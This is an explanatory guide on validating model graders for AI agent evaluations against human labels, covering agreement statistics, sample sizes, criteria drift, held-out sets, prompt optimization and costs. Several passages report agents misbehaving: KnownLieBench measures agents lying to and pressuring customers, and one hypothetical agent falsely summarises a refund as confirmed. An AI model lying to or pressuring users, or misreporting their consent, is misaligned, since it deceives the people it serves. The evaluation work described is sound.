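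An attempt passes in *ClawTrack* only if it has a good result and an average turn score of at least 0.60. The validation didn't test these pass decisions. The 20 models that Wu and colleagues tested on tasks without images average between 0.45 and 0.67, so many attempts probably score close to 0.60. A grader that scored every turn slightly too high would push some of them over the threshold and still correlate almost perfectly with the experts. The experts also used the same rubrics as the grader. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted most of these from 40 expert-written examples, and people reviewed the drafts. The high kappa is therefore good evidence that the grader applies the rubrics as people do, but weaker evidence that the rubrics reward the right behavior.

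Sun and colleagues' annotators didn't know which model they were reading, whether it had solved the puzzle or what the grader had decided. Their results allow a comparison between the grader and the experts themselves:

| Question about the conversation | Kappa among experts | Kappa, grader against expert majority |
|---|---|---|
| Did every claim come from a stated source? | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Did an agent ask the other for a specific fact? | 0.65 | 0.67 |
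| Did they combine both views before deciding? | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Did the receiving agent recompute the answer? | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The first column uses Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. On the first question, the grader agrees with the expert majority much better than the experts agree with each other. That doesn't show it is better than an expert, because a majority vote removes some individual errors and is easier to agree with. A fair comparison would also test each expert against the majority of the others. Suppose half of the conversations deserve a yes, and each expert is right 82% of the time, with independent errors. Two experts would then agree with a kappa of 0.41, while one expert would agree with the majority of three others with a kappa of 0.53. The grader's 0.71 is still above 0.53, so it may well be more consistent than a single expert on this question.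 On the second and third questions, its small lead could come entirely from the majority vote.

KnownLieBench required a grader to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 on both human-labelled sets, and people could reject at most 15% of the lies it reported. The paper calls this share, which is one minus precision, the false-positive rate, but that term usually means the share of honest dialogues that the grader flags. The second set came from experimental conditions that the researchers had not used in development, and annotators labelled it only after the grading instructions were final. Of five candidates, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 met both requirements.

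A test of 30 dialogues is noisy. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the first set with a kappa of 0.64, then scored 1.00 on the second. If half of the dialogues contain a lie, a grader needs about 26 correct labels out of 30 to reach the passing kappa of 0.70. A good grader that is right 90% of the time has an 82% chance of passing one test and a 68% chance of passing both, so requiring both rejects about a third of such graders. It also keeps out most mediocre graders, since one that is right 80% of the time has only a 7% chance of passing both.

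The researchers also used the labels to narrow the grader's job. At first the grader also reported whether the agent pressured the customer, but it disagreed with people on about a third of those cases, so the researchers left that answer out of the verdict.

### What 50 to 100 labels can show

A sample of 100 can contain very few failures, and the number of failures determines how precisely the developer knows the specificity:

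| True failures in the sample | 95% interval if the grader catches half | 95% interval if it catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | 60% to 98% |
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 83% to 94% |

With 50 to 100 labels, a developer can discover that a grader is useless or that two people read the rubric differently. If the sample is fairly balanced, the developer can also tell a grader that catches half of the failures from one that catches 90%. A sample this size is too small to separate 85% from 95%, so it can't show which of two decent graders is better. Even a grader that catches all 20 failures in a sample could be missing about 14% of failures in general.

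The intervals also assume that the cases are independent. Wu and colleagues compared 200 pairs of scores, which came from four questions about each of 50 turns, with two turns per task. If the grader misunderstood one task, it could get several scores wrong, so the 200 pairs provide less information than 200 independent cases would.

Small samples are most useful for learning why a grader errs. The refund developer can read all 14 disagreements in an afternoon and may see that most concern vague confirmations. To measure a specificity near 50% to within 10 points, the developer would need about 100 failures, and more to compare specificity across agents or types of task. The price of labels therefore limits how many of these questions the developer can answer.

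### When the human label is wrong

Experts sometimes disagree because a case can reasonably be read in more than one way. Sun and colleagues describe a pair of agents planning a route on a street map. One agent swapped the rows and columns of its own map and so reported walls that weren't there, such as one at (1, 3) that was really at (3, 1). Sun and colleagues count this as a claim without a source, but an annotator could reasonably say that the agent had a source and misread it. The low agreement on whether claims had a source partly reflects how strictly each expert applied the definition.

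Forcing cases that people disagree on into "pass" or "fail" makes the human labels look more certain than they are. If two people can't agree whether "ok, whatever" confirms a refund, a grader shouldn't lose points for choosing either answer. The developer can change the policy so that the case has an answer, or report the grader's accuracy separately for the cases that people agreed on from the start.

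Other labels are mistakes, and even a few can greatly change the grader's measured score. Suppose that 4 of the 10 refunds that people failed and the grader passed were in fact fine. The sample then contains 16 true failures instead of 20, and the grader's specificity rises from 50% to 63%. The developer should have people recheck some of the cases where they agreed with the grader as well as those where they disagreed, because human labels can also be too generous, as the review for *The Art of Building Verifiers* showed. If people recheck only the disagreements, every correction favors the grader, and they miss the cases that both got wrong.

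Automated tests can be a faulty reference too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems in which agents repair real software and a set of tests checks each repair. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and a report by The Decoder describe an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI also found broken tests in SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same kind.

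A developer who validated a model grader against such tests would mark it wrong whenever it accepted a good repair that the tests rejected. Revising the grader to agree with the tests would make it worse. OpenAI chose problems that strong agents kept failing, which is a sensible way to find these faults because such problems may be impossible to pass. However, this method can't find tests that accept bad repairs, because agents pass those.

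Experts can catch some faults in tasks and rubrics before any agent runs. For *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had experts carry out tasks in a simulated iPhone to confirm that the tasks were possible and the rubrics were correct. The verdicts of the model grader that applies the rubrics still need to be compared with human verdicts.

### Why a second model cannot replace the labels

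Developers can check one model grader against another without collecting human labels, but agreement between the two can't show that the scores are right. In the refund example, a second grader could make the same 14 mistakes as the first. The two would then agree on all 100 conversations, and both would miss half of the failures. Wu and colleagues regraded the same trajectories with four models and found an average correlation of 0.81. They reasonably conclude that the rubrics determine the scores more than the choice of model does. The highest correlation, 0.87, was between two Gemini models, as one would expect if related models grade in similar ways. Correlation also doesn't measure leniency, so two graders can correlate perfectly even if one scores everything 0.2 higher.

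KnownLieBench compared graders more directly by regrading a larger set of dialogues with each candidate and measuring how far the results were from those of GPT-5.1, its chosen grader. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had passed the check against human labels, differed by an average of 6.8 percentage points on how often agents lied, partly because the software counted its malformed output as "no lie". Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed the check, differed by only 3.4 points. A developer who used GPT-5.1 as the reference would therefore have preferred Gemini, which the human labels had ruled out. Regrading was still useful for checking the study's broad conclusions, because with every grader, agents lied more when told to than when they merely had an incentive.

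Running one grader repeatedly also fails to reveal mistakes it makes every time. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) runs a grader several times on each part of a task, takes the majority verdict, and uses the variation between runs to find unstable verdicts. If the grader passes a part in a share z of the runs, the variance is z(1 − z), which is highest when the runs split evenly. But if it wrongly passes the same refund in every run, z = 1 and the variance is zero, the same as for a part it correctly passes every time.

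When two graders disagree, one of them must be wrong, so if they give different verdicts on 20 of 100 refunds, they have made at least 20 mistakes between them. The developer can have people check those 20 first. People should also check a random sample of the other 80, because any mistakes that both graders made will be among them.

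## Revising the grader until it can be used

The refund grader isn't ready for use, because it passed half of the bad refunds in the sample of 100 conversations. Its developer can use its 14 disagreements with the human labels to revise it, but doing so turns all 100 conversations into development cases, and a good score on them no longer proves much. So the developer has people label a second batch, the held-out set, and doesn't read it until the revision is finished.

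### Sorting the disagreements

Rewording the prompt helps only if the prompt caused the wrong verdict. The developer first reads each disagreement and notes its cause. The 14 might divide like this:

| Cause | Wrong passes | Wrong failures | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague criterion | 6 | 1 | The grader counted the customer's first request for a refund as confirmation | Rewrite the line |
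| Missing evidence | 2 | 1 | The refund tool's log showed an error, but the grader never received the log | Supply the log |
| Wrong human label | 1 | 1 | The annotator overlooked a "yes" in a long chat | Correct the label |
| Model error | 1 | 1 | The grader quoted the policy correctly and then misapplied it | Leave it for now, or try a stronger model |

A criterion can seem clear to its author and still be vague. Anthropic suggests asking whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Hamel Husain, who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, gives an example in his guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* in which an agent cancels a customer's flight without asking for confirmation. The attempt passes because the customer got what they wanted, and the written comment mentions the missing confirmation only as something to improve. Under the shop's policy,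 the same behavior would fail, so the shop's rubric has to say that canceling without confirmation is a failure.

Other criteria are precise but contradict the agent's instructions. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that in some of its own tasks it had told agents to reach a certain score, but the grading required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

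Anthropic recommends letting the grader answer "unknown" when it lacks information, which makes missing evidence easier to spot. A person should then decide the cases marked "unknown". If the developer drops them instead, the pass rate will cover only the conversations that were easy to grade.

### One change per round

The developer now corrects the two labels and starts on the largest group, the vague confirmations. The line in the rubric goes through three versions:

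| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The customer explicitly confirmed the refund. |
| First rewrite | Before calling the refund tool, the agent named the item and the amount, and the customer then agreed. "Yes", "sure, I guess" and "ok, whatever" count as agreement. An earlier request for a refund does not. Quote the customer's message. |
| Second rewrite | Before the agent called the refund tool, either side had named the item and the amount, and the customer then agreed. (The rest is unchanged.) |

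After each change, the developer reruns the grader on all 100 conversations:

| Step | Wrong passes | Wrong failures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 10 | 4 | 86% |
| Two human labels corrected | 9 | 3 | 88% |
| First rewrite | 3 | 5 | 92% |
| Second rewrite | 3 | 2 | 95% |
| Grader receives the tool log and earlier chats | 1 | 1 | 98% |

The first rewrite fixed all seven vague cases but broke three others. In those three, the customer had named the water bottle and its price, the agent had asked "Shall I go ahead?" and the customer had said yes. Under the new line, the grader failed them because the agent itself hadn't named the amount. If the developer had rerun only the 14 disagreements, they would have missed these errors. If they had also changed the grader's tools in the same round, it would have been harder to tell which change caused the errors.

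Husain describes a real case of this kind at Honeycomb, a software company whose assistant turns plain English requests into database queries. In each round, he sent Honeycomb's expert a spreadsheet with the request, the query, and the grader's verdict and critique. The expert added his own verdict and critique, which Husain used to revise the grader's prompt. After three rounds, the grader and the expert agreed more than 90% of the time on a set where about half the queries were bad. That figure was measured during the revision, so agreement on new queries may have been lower.

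Husain wants each critique to be detailed enough for a new employee to understand, and he puts some of them into the grader's prompt as examples. After two rounds he looks mainly for more cases of the errors he has already found, but still draws some cases at random. His expert saw the grader's opinion before giving his own, which is fine for finding out why the two disagree but not for the final test.

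Once the grader agrees with people on 98% of the conversations used to revise it, the refund developer tests it on the held-out set. There it might agree with people on 91 of the 100 conversations and catch 16 of the 20 bad refunds. A drop like this is normal, and 91% is the better estimate of how the grader will do in use.

### Criteria drift

The people who label conversations may also change their minds about what counts as a good refund. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade, but grading helps them discover what their criteria are. They may redefine, add or drop criteria as they go.

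Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps people build graders. It generates criteria and, for each one, writes several candidate checks, either as code or as a prompt for a model grader. The user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. GPT-3.5-Turbo had produced the outputs by identifying and describing up to three well-known people or other entities in each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. The researchers then looked for common themes in their own notes and the session transcripts.

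Seven of the nine participants started with criteria, and the other two graded five to ten outputs first. One of those two said that grading had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. A participant who had started with criteria regretted it and thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Several participants changed earlier marks, and three reopened their criteria before the session ended. When asked whether the finished checks matched their own marks, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

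A qualitative study of nine volunteers can show that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is. The volunteers had answered a call for people interested in this problem, and most worked on the same short task. On the other hand, a refund conversation gives people much more to reconsider than a tweet does. Honeycomb's expert similarly told Husain that the grader's reasoning made him realize he had been inconsistent on some edge cases. He may have clarified his own standard, or the grader may have swayed him. Relabelling a few cases without seeing the grader's reasoning would help to tell which.

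Shankar and colleagues also tested whether it helps to let people choose the criteria. They compared EvalGen with SPADE, which is fully automatic, on two sets of outputs that two of the researchers had labelled. For product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's caught 49%, while both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. For summaries of medical calls, both caught only 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. Neither system produced a grader that a developer could safely use without supervision. Human input improved accuracy only for the product descriptions, though EvalGen needed fewer checks in both cases.

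Criteria drift creates extra work because it makes old labels out of date. Suppose the refund annotators notice, halfway through the second batch, that some customers agreed to a refund without knowing that the shop would deduct postage. They decide that the agent must state the amount after deductions. Of the 80 conversations they had labelled as good in the first batch, 12 fail under the new rule. A grader that applies the new rule perfectly would pass only 68 of the 80, so its sensitivity against the old labels would be 85%. A developer who trusted those labels would mistake the 12 failures for grader errors and might restore the old rule to correct them.

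People now have to relabel every conversation that the new rule could affect, in both the development and held-out sets. This takes less time if they recorded a separate answer for each criterion, because the developer can then pick out the conversations that involved a deduction. If they recorded only "pass" or "fail", someone has to read everything again. It therefore makes sense for people to label 20 or 30 conversations and argue about the criteria before they label hundreds.

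### How a held-out set wears out

If the grader does badly on the held-out set, each time the developer revises it and tests it on the same set again, the result becomes less trustworthy, even if the developer looks only at the score. Suppose a developer writes ten versions of the prompt, each of which is right 85% of the time, and tests them all on the same 100 conversations. The standard error of each score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points, so some versions will score higher than others by luck. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 90% on average. Real versions of one prompt share many of their errors, so the top score would be less inflated, but the version that earned it would still be right only 85% of the time on new conversations.

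A fixed pass mark doesn't prevent this. A grader that is right 80% of the time had only a 7% chance of passing both of KnownLieBench's tests. A developer who tried ten such graders with independent errors would have a 52% chance of at least one passing.

Reading the held-out conversations does more damage, because a case that the developer has used to revise the grader can no longer serve as an independent test of it. Developers usually guard against this by splitting the labeled cases into three sets. They use the training set to find errors, the validation set to choose between versions, and the test set once, at the end. If the grader fails that test, the test cases can be added to the training set, and people have to label new ones.

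The split only works if no task appears in more than one group. Eight attempts at the same refund task, for example, should all go into the same group. Otherwise the final test could include tasks that were already used to revise the grader.

### Freezing and stopping

Before the final test, the developer freezes the grader. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) did this in *Skill Coverage*, which studies "skills", or reusable written instructions for agents, and checks whether an agent used a given instruction during a trajectory. A model grader labels each pair of instruction and trajectory as "not covered", "pass" or "fail". Two people first labelled a sample of pairs independently to check whether the rubric gave reproducible answers. The grader, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then labelled the same pairs. It agreed with the human labels 88.58% of the time on whether the agent used the instruction, and 81.89%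 of the time on all three labels. Tan and colleagues then fixed the prompt, the format of the evidence and the rule for turning answers into labels, and ran the grader on the full benchmark.

They froze the prompt after comparing the grader with people. This is a problem only if the comparison led them to change the grader, because the 81.89% would then describe an earlier version. Even a small correction after the test, such as a clearer sentence about postage, creates a new, untested grader. Freezing the prompt before the comparison avoids this doubt.

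The developer also needs a rule for when to stop revising, and should write it down before the first round, when no result can influence it. For the refund grader it might read:

- Go to the held-out test when two rounds in a row each fix fewer than two development cases.
- Use the grader if it passes at least 90% of good refunds and catches at least 80% of bad ones in that test.
- After six rounds or two failed tests, stop and have people check confirmations.

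The thresholds depend on how the verdicts will be used. Twenty bad refunds give only a rough estimate of the share caught, so a cautious developer would set higher thresholds or collect more bad refunds to test the grader on.

Some graders never become good enough to use. Husain has seen the process fail when the agent's job was too broad for anyone to define success, when the expert wrote poor critiques, and when people expected more agreement than was feasible. He tries to fix the cause and, if that doesn't work, relies more on human labels. A developer can also keep the grader for the judgments it makes well. The refund grader could still decide whether the agent explained itself clearly, while people judge confirmations.

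### RAND's comparison of grader designs

A developer who is stuck at 85% may consider a more elaborate grader instead of another rewrite. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested whether that helps. They work at RAND, an American research organization, and compared five designs:

- A single rubric puts the instructions, the scale and the answer to grade into one prompt.
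- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first.
- A list of items has the grader check each required item in a separate call and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition has a model split the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- Prompt optimization uses the software library DSPy to search for a better prompt automatically.

They used five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and four sets of work that experts had scored: 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 answers to biology questions, and the trajectories of agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. Only the last set involves agents. They measured the normalized mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the grader's score and the expert's, as a share of the scoring scale. On a 0-to-6 scale, an error of 10% means the grader is off by 0.6 points on average.

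Their headline result is that the single rubric cut this error by 9 to 25 percentage points. However, the comparison is with weaker models, and those models used the single-rubric prompt too. The 9 points are the gain over GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA task. The 21 to 25 points are the gain over Prometheus 1, an older open model trained for grading, on the harmful requests. These figures therefore show how much a better model helps. To judge the designs, one has to compare them within the same model. For GPT-4.1, the errors were:

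| Material | Single rubric | Items or subcriteria | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| DNA-ordering agents | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |

Across the five models and four sets, the single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of 20 comparisons and tied for lowest in one more, though many of its leads are within the margin of error. Three of its five losses were on the biology answers, where smaller models did better when they checked one item at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on those answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5% with this method.

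DSPy's results were erratic. Because expert labels are scarce, Dev and colleagues had it optimize prompts on synthetic answers written by one model and scored by another. They suspect that the prompts fitted those answers too closely and then failed on real ones. That may be right, but on the DNA task four different models had exactly the same error, 18.8%, which suggests that the optimized graders were giving identical scores, perhaps because of a fault in the prompt or the software. In either case, checking the graders against real expert labels would have exposed the problem before use.

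The study also compared GPT-4.1 with nonexperts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 of the essays, and three research assistants graded the 48 biology answers. In the most conservative analysis, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, but only the essay difference was statistically significant. Three people per subject are too few to represent nonexperts in general. Dev and colleagues call this a small, preliminary pilot.

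Anthropic, by contrast, advises developers to grade each dimension of a task with a separate model call. The two approaches may suit different rubrics. An expert's score for an essay is an overall impression that adding up subcriteria may not reproduce, whereas a refund has conditions that hold or fail separately, such as the confirmation and the entry in the database. The refund developer could reasonably start with one prompt and split it only if that improves the results on validation cases.

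### Letting a model revise the prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate the cycle of reading errors and rewriting the prompt. Their algorithm's name is short for Genetic-Pareto. For the refund grader, it would work like this:

1. Divide the labelled conversations into a feedback set and a validation set. Run the starting prompt on every validation conversation and record a score for each, such as 1 for a verdict that matches the human label and 0 for one that doesn't.
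2. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
3. Run that prompt on a few conversations from the feedback set. Collect the grader's reasoning, its scores and any written explanation of the correct answer.
4. Show all of this to a language model and ask it to diagnose the errors and rewrite the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few conversations. If its average score has improved, add it to the pool and run it on the whole validation set. Otherwise discard it.
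6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

The "Pareto" part is the choice in step 2. Suppose the pool holds three prompts, with these scores on three validation conversations:

| Prompt | Vague confirmation | Wrong item | Tool error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

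The algorithm drops C, because A does at least as well on every conversation and better on one. It keeps B, the only prompt that handles the tool error. It then picks a prompt to revise at random, with probability proportional to the number of conversations on which that prompt has the top score, which gives A a probability of 2/3 and B 1/3. If it always revised the prompt with the best average, it could get stuck on small variations of A and never use B's way of handling the tool error. In a test on four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, this selection rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

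Agrawal and colleagues tested the whole method on six tasks, including mathematics, following instructions and answering questions that require several searches. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average score rose from 53.0 to 65.2. A variant that also merges parts of different candidates reached 66.4, but merging lowered the average for Qwen3 8B. The budget for Qwen3 8B was between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task (a rollout is one run of the system plus its scoring). Most of these were used to score candidates on the validation set. For a grader, that would mean thousands of gradings of the same few hundred labelled conversations. Because the algorithm uses the validation labels so often, its final validation score is too high, and the developer still needs an untouched test set.

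*Judge the Judge* (Mabrouk, 2026) applies the method to grading an agent, which none of the six tasks involves. Mabrouk heads Agenta, a company whose product includes evaluation tools, so he has a commercial interest in the approach. His grader decides whether an airline's support agent followed policy. He used 480 trajectories for optimization and 112 for validation, and kept all attempts at the same task in the same set. Accuracy on the validation set rose from 61% to 74%. The gain reported in the published code is smaller, from 65.2% to 69.6%, or five more trajectories graded correctly.

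About 62% of his whole collection complied with the policy, so a grader that passed everything would have scored about as well as the starting prompt. The improved grader learned to recognize some violations, but about one in four of its verdicts was still wrong. Mabrouk also tried several models and starting prompts before he got this result. If he chose between them by their scores on the same 112 trajectories, the 74% somewhat overstates the grader's accuracy.

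The method depended heavily on the written explanations attached to the labels. The starting prompt had almost no policy in it, and the optimizer learned the rules from these explanations. It could not have learned from a bare "non-compliant" label that the agent should have checked whether the ticket was eligible for cancellation. An AI generated the explanations from the benchmark's own checks, so the 74% measures agreement with those derived labels rather than with people.

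An optimizer also treats every disagreement as a fault in the prompt. It can fix a vague criterion, but it can't supply a missing tool log or detect that the annotators have changed their minds about postage. It will also fit the prompt to wrong human labels as if they were right. Husain has had little success with optimizers and usually edits prompts by hand. A sensible compromise is to sort the disagreements and repair the labels first, then run the optimizer for a few steps and read the prompts it produces before paying for a long search.

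### What reopens the work

A frozen grader stays valid only while the conditions of its test hold. Four kinds of change call for another check:

| Change | Are the old labels still usable? | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New grader model | Yes | Rerun all labelled conversations and repeat the final test |
| New agent | Yes, but they cover only the old agent's behavior | Label a sample of the new agent's conversations |
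| New tasks, such as exchanges | Yes, for refunds | Add criteria and labels for exchanges |
| Changed policy | Not where the changed rule applies | Rewrite the criterion, relabel the affected conversations and repeat the final test |

A new grader model takes the least work of these to check because people don't have to label anything at first, but the old prompt may work less well with it. When Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini, the average gain was 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized directly for GPT-4.1 Mini. Much of the improvement carried over, but a grader that had only just passed its test could fail after such a switch.

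A new agent needs new labels because it may fail in ways that the old one didn't. It might write the summary "You have confirmed a refund of $54.04" when the customer never agreed, and a grader that had only seen more obvious mistakes might accept it. A sudden rise in the pass rate after a change of agent is therefore a reason to read some conversations. Anthropic doesn't trust scores until someone has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts.

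Some changes come without warning, such as when customers start asking about a new product or a provider updates a model without changing its name. Husain repeats the human review at regular intervals as well as after any material change, and the shop could do the same by reviewing a small random sample each month. Somebody also has to be responsible for keeping the grader up to date, because the person who rewrites the shop's returns policy may not know that a grader depends on it. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the evaluation software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks.

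## What building and keeping a grader costs

A model may grade a refund conversation for less than a dollar, but that price leaves out most of the work that makes the verdict trustworthy. The shop has four costs to pay:

- human labels, both for the conversations that guide the revision and for the final test
- engineering time, which goes into reading disagreements and rewriting the rubric in each round
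- model calls, during the revision and for every trajectory the grader scores afterwards
- revalidation, when a new agent, task or policy makes the old test out of date

### The break-even point

Suppose a human label costs h and a model verdict costs m. Two people label each of D development conversations and K test conversations. The developer goes through R rounds, each of which takes engineering time worth e and a fresh run of the grader on all D conversations. The set-up cost is then

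S = 2hD + Re + RDm + 2hK

If each revalidation costs r, and the shop has paid for V of them by the time it has graded N trajectories, the totals are

model grader: S + Vr + mN

one human reader: hN

The model grader becomes cheaper once N passes

N* = (S + Vr) / (h − m)

The figures below are illustrative. A human label costs $30 and a model verdict $0.50.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
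| Labels for 200 development conversations | 2 × 200 × $30 | $12,000 |
| Engineering | 4 rounds × $800 | $3,200 |
| Model calls during the revision | 4 × 200 × $0.50 | $400 |
| Labels for 100 fresh test conversations | 2 × 100 × $30 | $6,000 |
| Total | | $21,600 |

Each verdict saves $29.50, so the shop recovers the $21,600 after about 730 trajectories. One full run of the 115 retail tasks produces 920 trajectories, which would leave the shop about $5,500 ahead. Each later revalidation with 100 fresh conversations costs $6,000, which takes about 200 more trajectories to recover.

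Human labels make up 83% of the set-up cost. The developer buys 600 of them, enough to grade 600 trajectories once each. If one person would otherwise grade each trajectory, the grader can't break even before 600 trajectories, however cheap the model is, unless the developer buys fewer labels. If two people would otherwise read each one, the grader saves $59.50 per trajectory and breaks even after about 360.

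### What moves it

| Change to the example | Set-up cost | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $21,600 | 732 |
| Ten rounds instead of four | $27,000 | 915 |
| The grader fails its final test and needs a fresh test set | $27,600 | 936 |
| Trajectories are three times as long, and both prices triple | $58,400 | 660 |
| The same long trajectories, but a verdict costs $15 | $69,200 | 923 |
| Short answers that a person can label for $3 | $5,400 | 2,160 |

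Longer trajectories barely change the break-even point if the prices of human and agent grading rise together, because more expensive human labels increase both the set-up cost and the savings. Length matters more if the grader needs many steps to handle a long trajectory. Short answers have the latest break-even point because people already grade them cheaply and the engineering costs the same.

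An extra round costs $900 and adds about 30 trajectories. A failed final test costs as much as six or seven rounds, so it makes sense to do another round on the development set before running the final test. Changing the criteria can cost even more. If a new rule on postage forces people to relabel all 200 development conversations, that costs another $12,000, or about 400 trajectories.

A grader may never recover its set-up cost if the agent changes often. Suppose the shop replaces the agent's model after every 500 trajectories. The grader saves $14,750 on each batch of 500, but revalidation takes $6,000 of that, so the shop needs roughly 1,230 trajectories to recover the set-up cost. If it replaces the model after every 250, it needs about 3,900. With fewer than about 200 trajectories between changes, each revalidation costs more than the grader saves. Replacing the grader's own model requires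 no new labels, so checking the new model on all 300 labelled conversations costs only $150, plus any rounds of rewriting.

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the shop a reason to revalidate its grader even when the new agent seems similar to the old one. In the study, teams of agents solved the same escape-room puzzles using five different models. DeepSeek-R1 made no planning errors but failed 54% of the steps in which an agent had to pick out a clue among distractions. The other four models failed at most 3% of those steps, but one of them, GPT-5.4, went wrong in 34% of its planning steps. A grader validated on one model's failures would have had to detect quite different ones after a switch.

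### OSWorld-Pro

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of what human and model grading cost. The NVIDIA researchers study agents that operate Linux desktops. In one task, the agent must build a spreadsheet, a report that draws on it and a set of slides. The 305 tasks have about nine subgoals each. For every step an agent took, annotators recorded which subgoal it was aiming at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

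The labelling produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 person-hours, or over 16 hours per task. An annotator needed 5 to 20 hours for a task. A reviewer then labelled the same task without seeing the annotator's work, compared the two sets of labels, and sent the task back if they differed on more than 5% of steps. Wang and colleagues had first asked reviewers only to comment on the annotator's labels, but the tasks were so long that reviewers struggled to give thorough feedback.

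They then had three OpenAI models grade the same trajectories at several levels of reasoning effort. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a grader can't score well just by giving the most common answer. The table shows the average macro-F1 over the four questions, the share of subgoals whose final status the grader got right, and the estimated cost of grading all 305 tasks.

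| Grader | Macro-F1 | Subgoals right | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 95.4 | 95.6% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 82.0 | 94.1% | $249.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum reasoning | 80.9 | 93.9% | $155.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 74.8 | 83.8% | $188.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 75.7 | 91.2% | $15.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 71.0 | 84.3% | $9.53 |

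The best grader, Sol, costs about 82 cents per trajectory. The human labels would have cost $25,000 even at $5 an hour, or 100 times as much as one pass with Sol. Luna at maximum reasoning costs 5 cents and may be good enough for a developer who only wants to know which subgoals the agent completed. It is also better than Sol without reasoning, which costs 12 times as much. The token counts imply that input makes up about 70% of Sol's cost even at maximum reasoning.

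Spending more did little to improve grading on the hardest question, whether a subgoal was feasible. Human reviewers reached a Macro-F1 of 91.6 on this question. At maximum reasoning, Luna scored 58.9 and Sol scored 61.9. Sol did better without any reasoning, scoring 67.5, because more reasoning made it less likely to call a subgoal infeasible. A developer who needs to know whether subgoals are feasible would still have to pay human reviewers.

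The $249.60 also leaves out the work of designing the grader. Wang and colleagues first made a separate call for every pair of step and subgoal, or about 500 calls for an average trajectory. They then tried one call per step, which was slow because each call needed the results of earlier ones. The final design sends the whole trajectory in a single call. They also tried "tens of variations" of the prompt between these designs, but don't state how many hours or calls those took. The final design is harder for others to copy because a request can contain hundreds of screenshots and reach 500 megabytes, and only the GPT-5.6 models accepted requests of that size.

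### PaperBench's grader

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics break the papers down into 8,316 requirements, about 416 per paper, and the grader checks each one in a separate call. To test the grader, the team graded attempts at five papers by hand.

| Grader | F1 | Cost per attempt |
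|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |
| Human expert | treated as ideal | $1,200 |

The price of human grading assumes 12 hours at $100 an hour. This may be too low, because Starace and colleagues report that grading took "tens of hours" per paper in early trials. Their grader uses o3-mini, which nearly matched o1 at less than a tenth of the price. Grading an attempt with o1 would have cost twice the $400 they estimate for running the agent that produced it.

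Their figures allow a rough break-even calculation. If they graded one attempt for each of the five papers, the human labels cost $6,000 at the assumed rate. Running all five models on those attempts would have cost about $5,500 more, mostly for o1. With o3-mini saving $1,134 per attempt, they would recover both sums after about ten attempts, and they ran agents 646 times in all. The true break-even point is higher because this leaves out engineering time, which they don't report. Five papers are also weak evidence that the grader can be trusted on the other papers.

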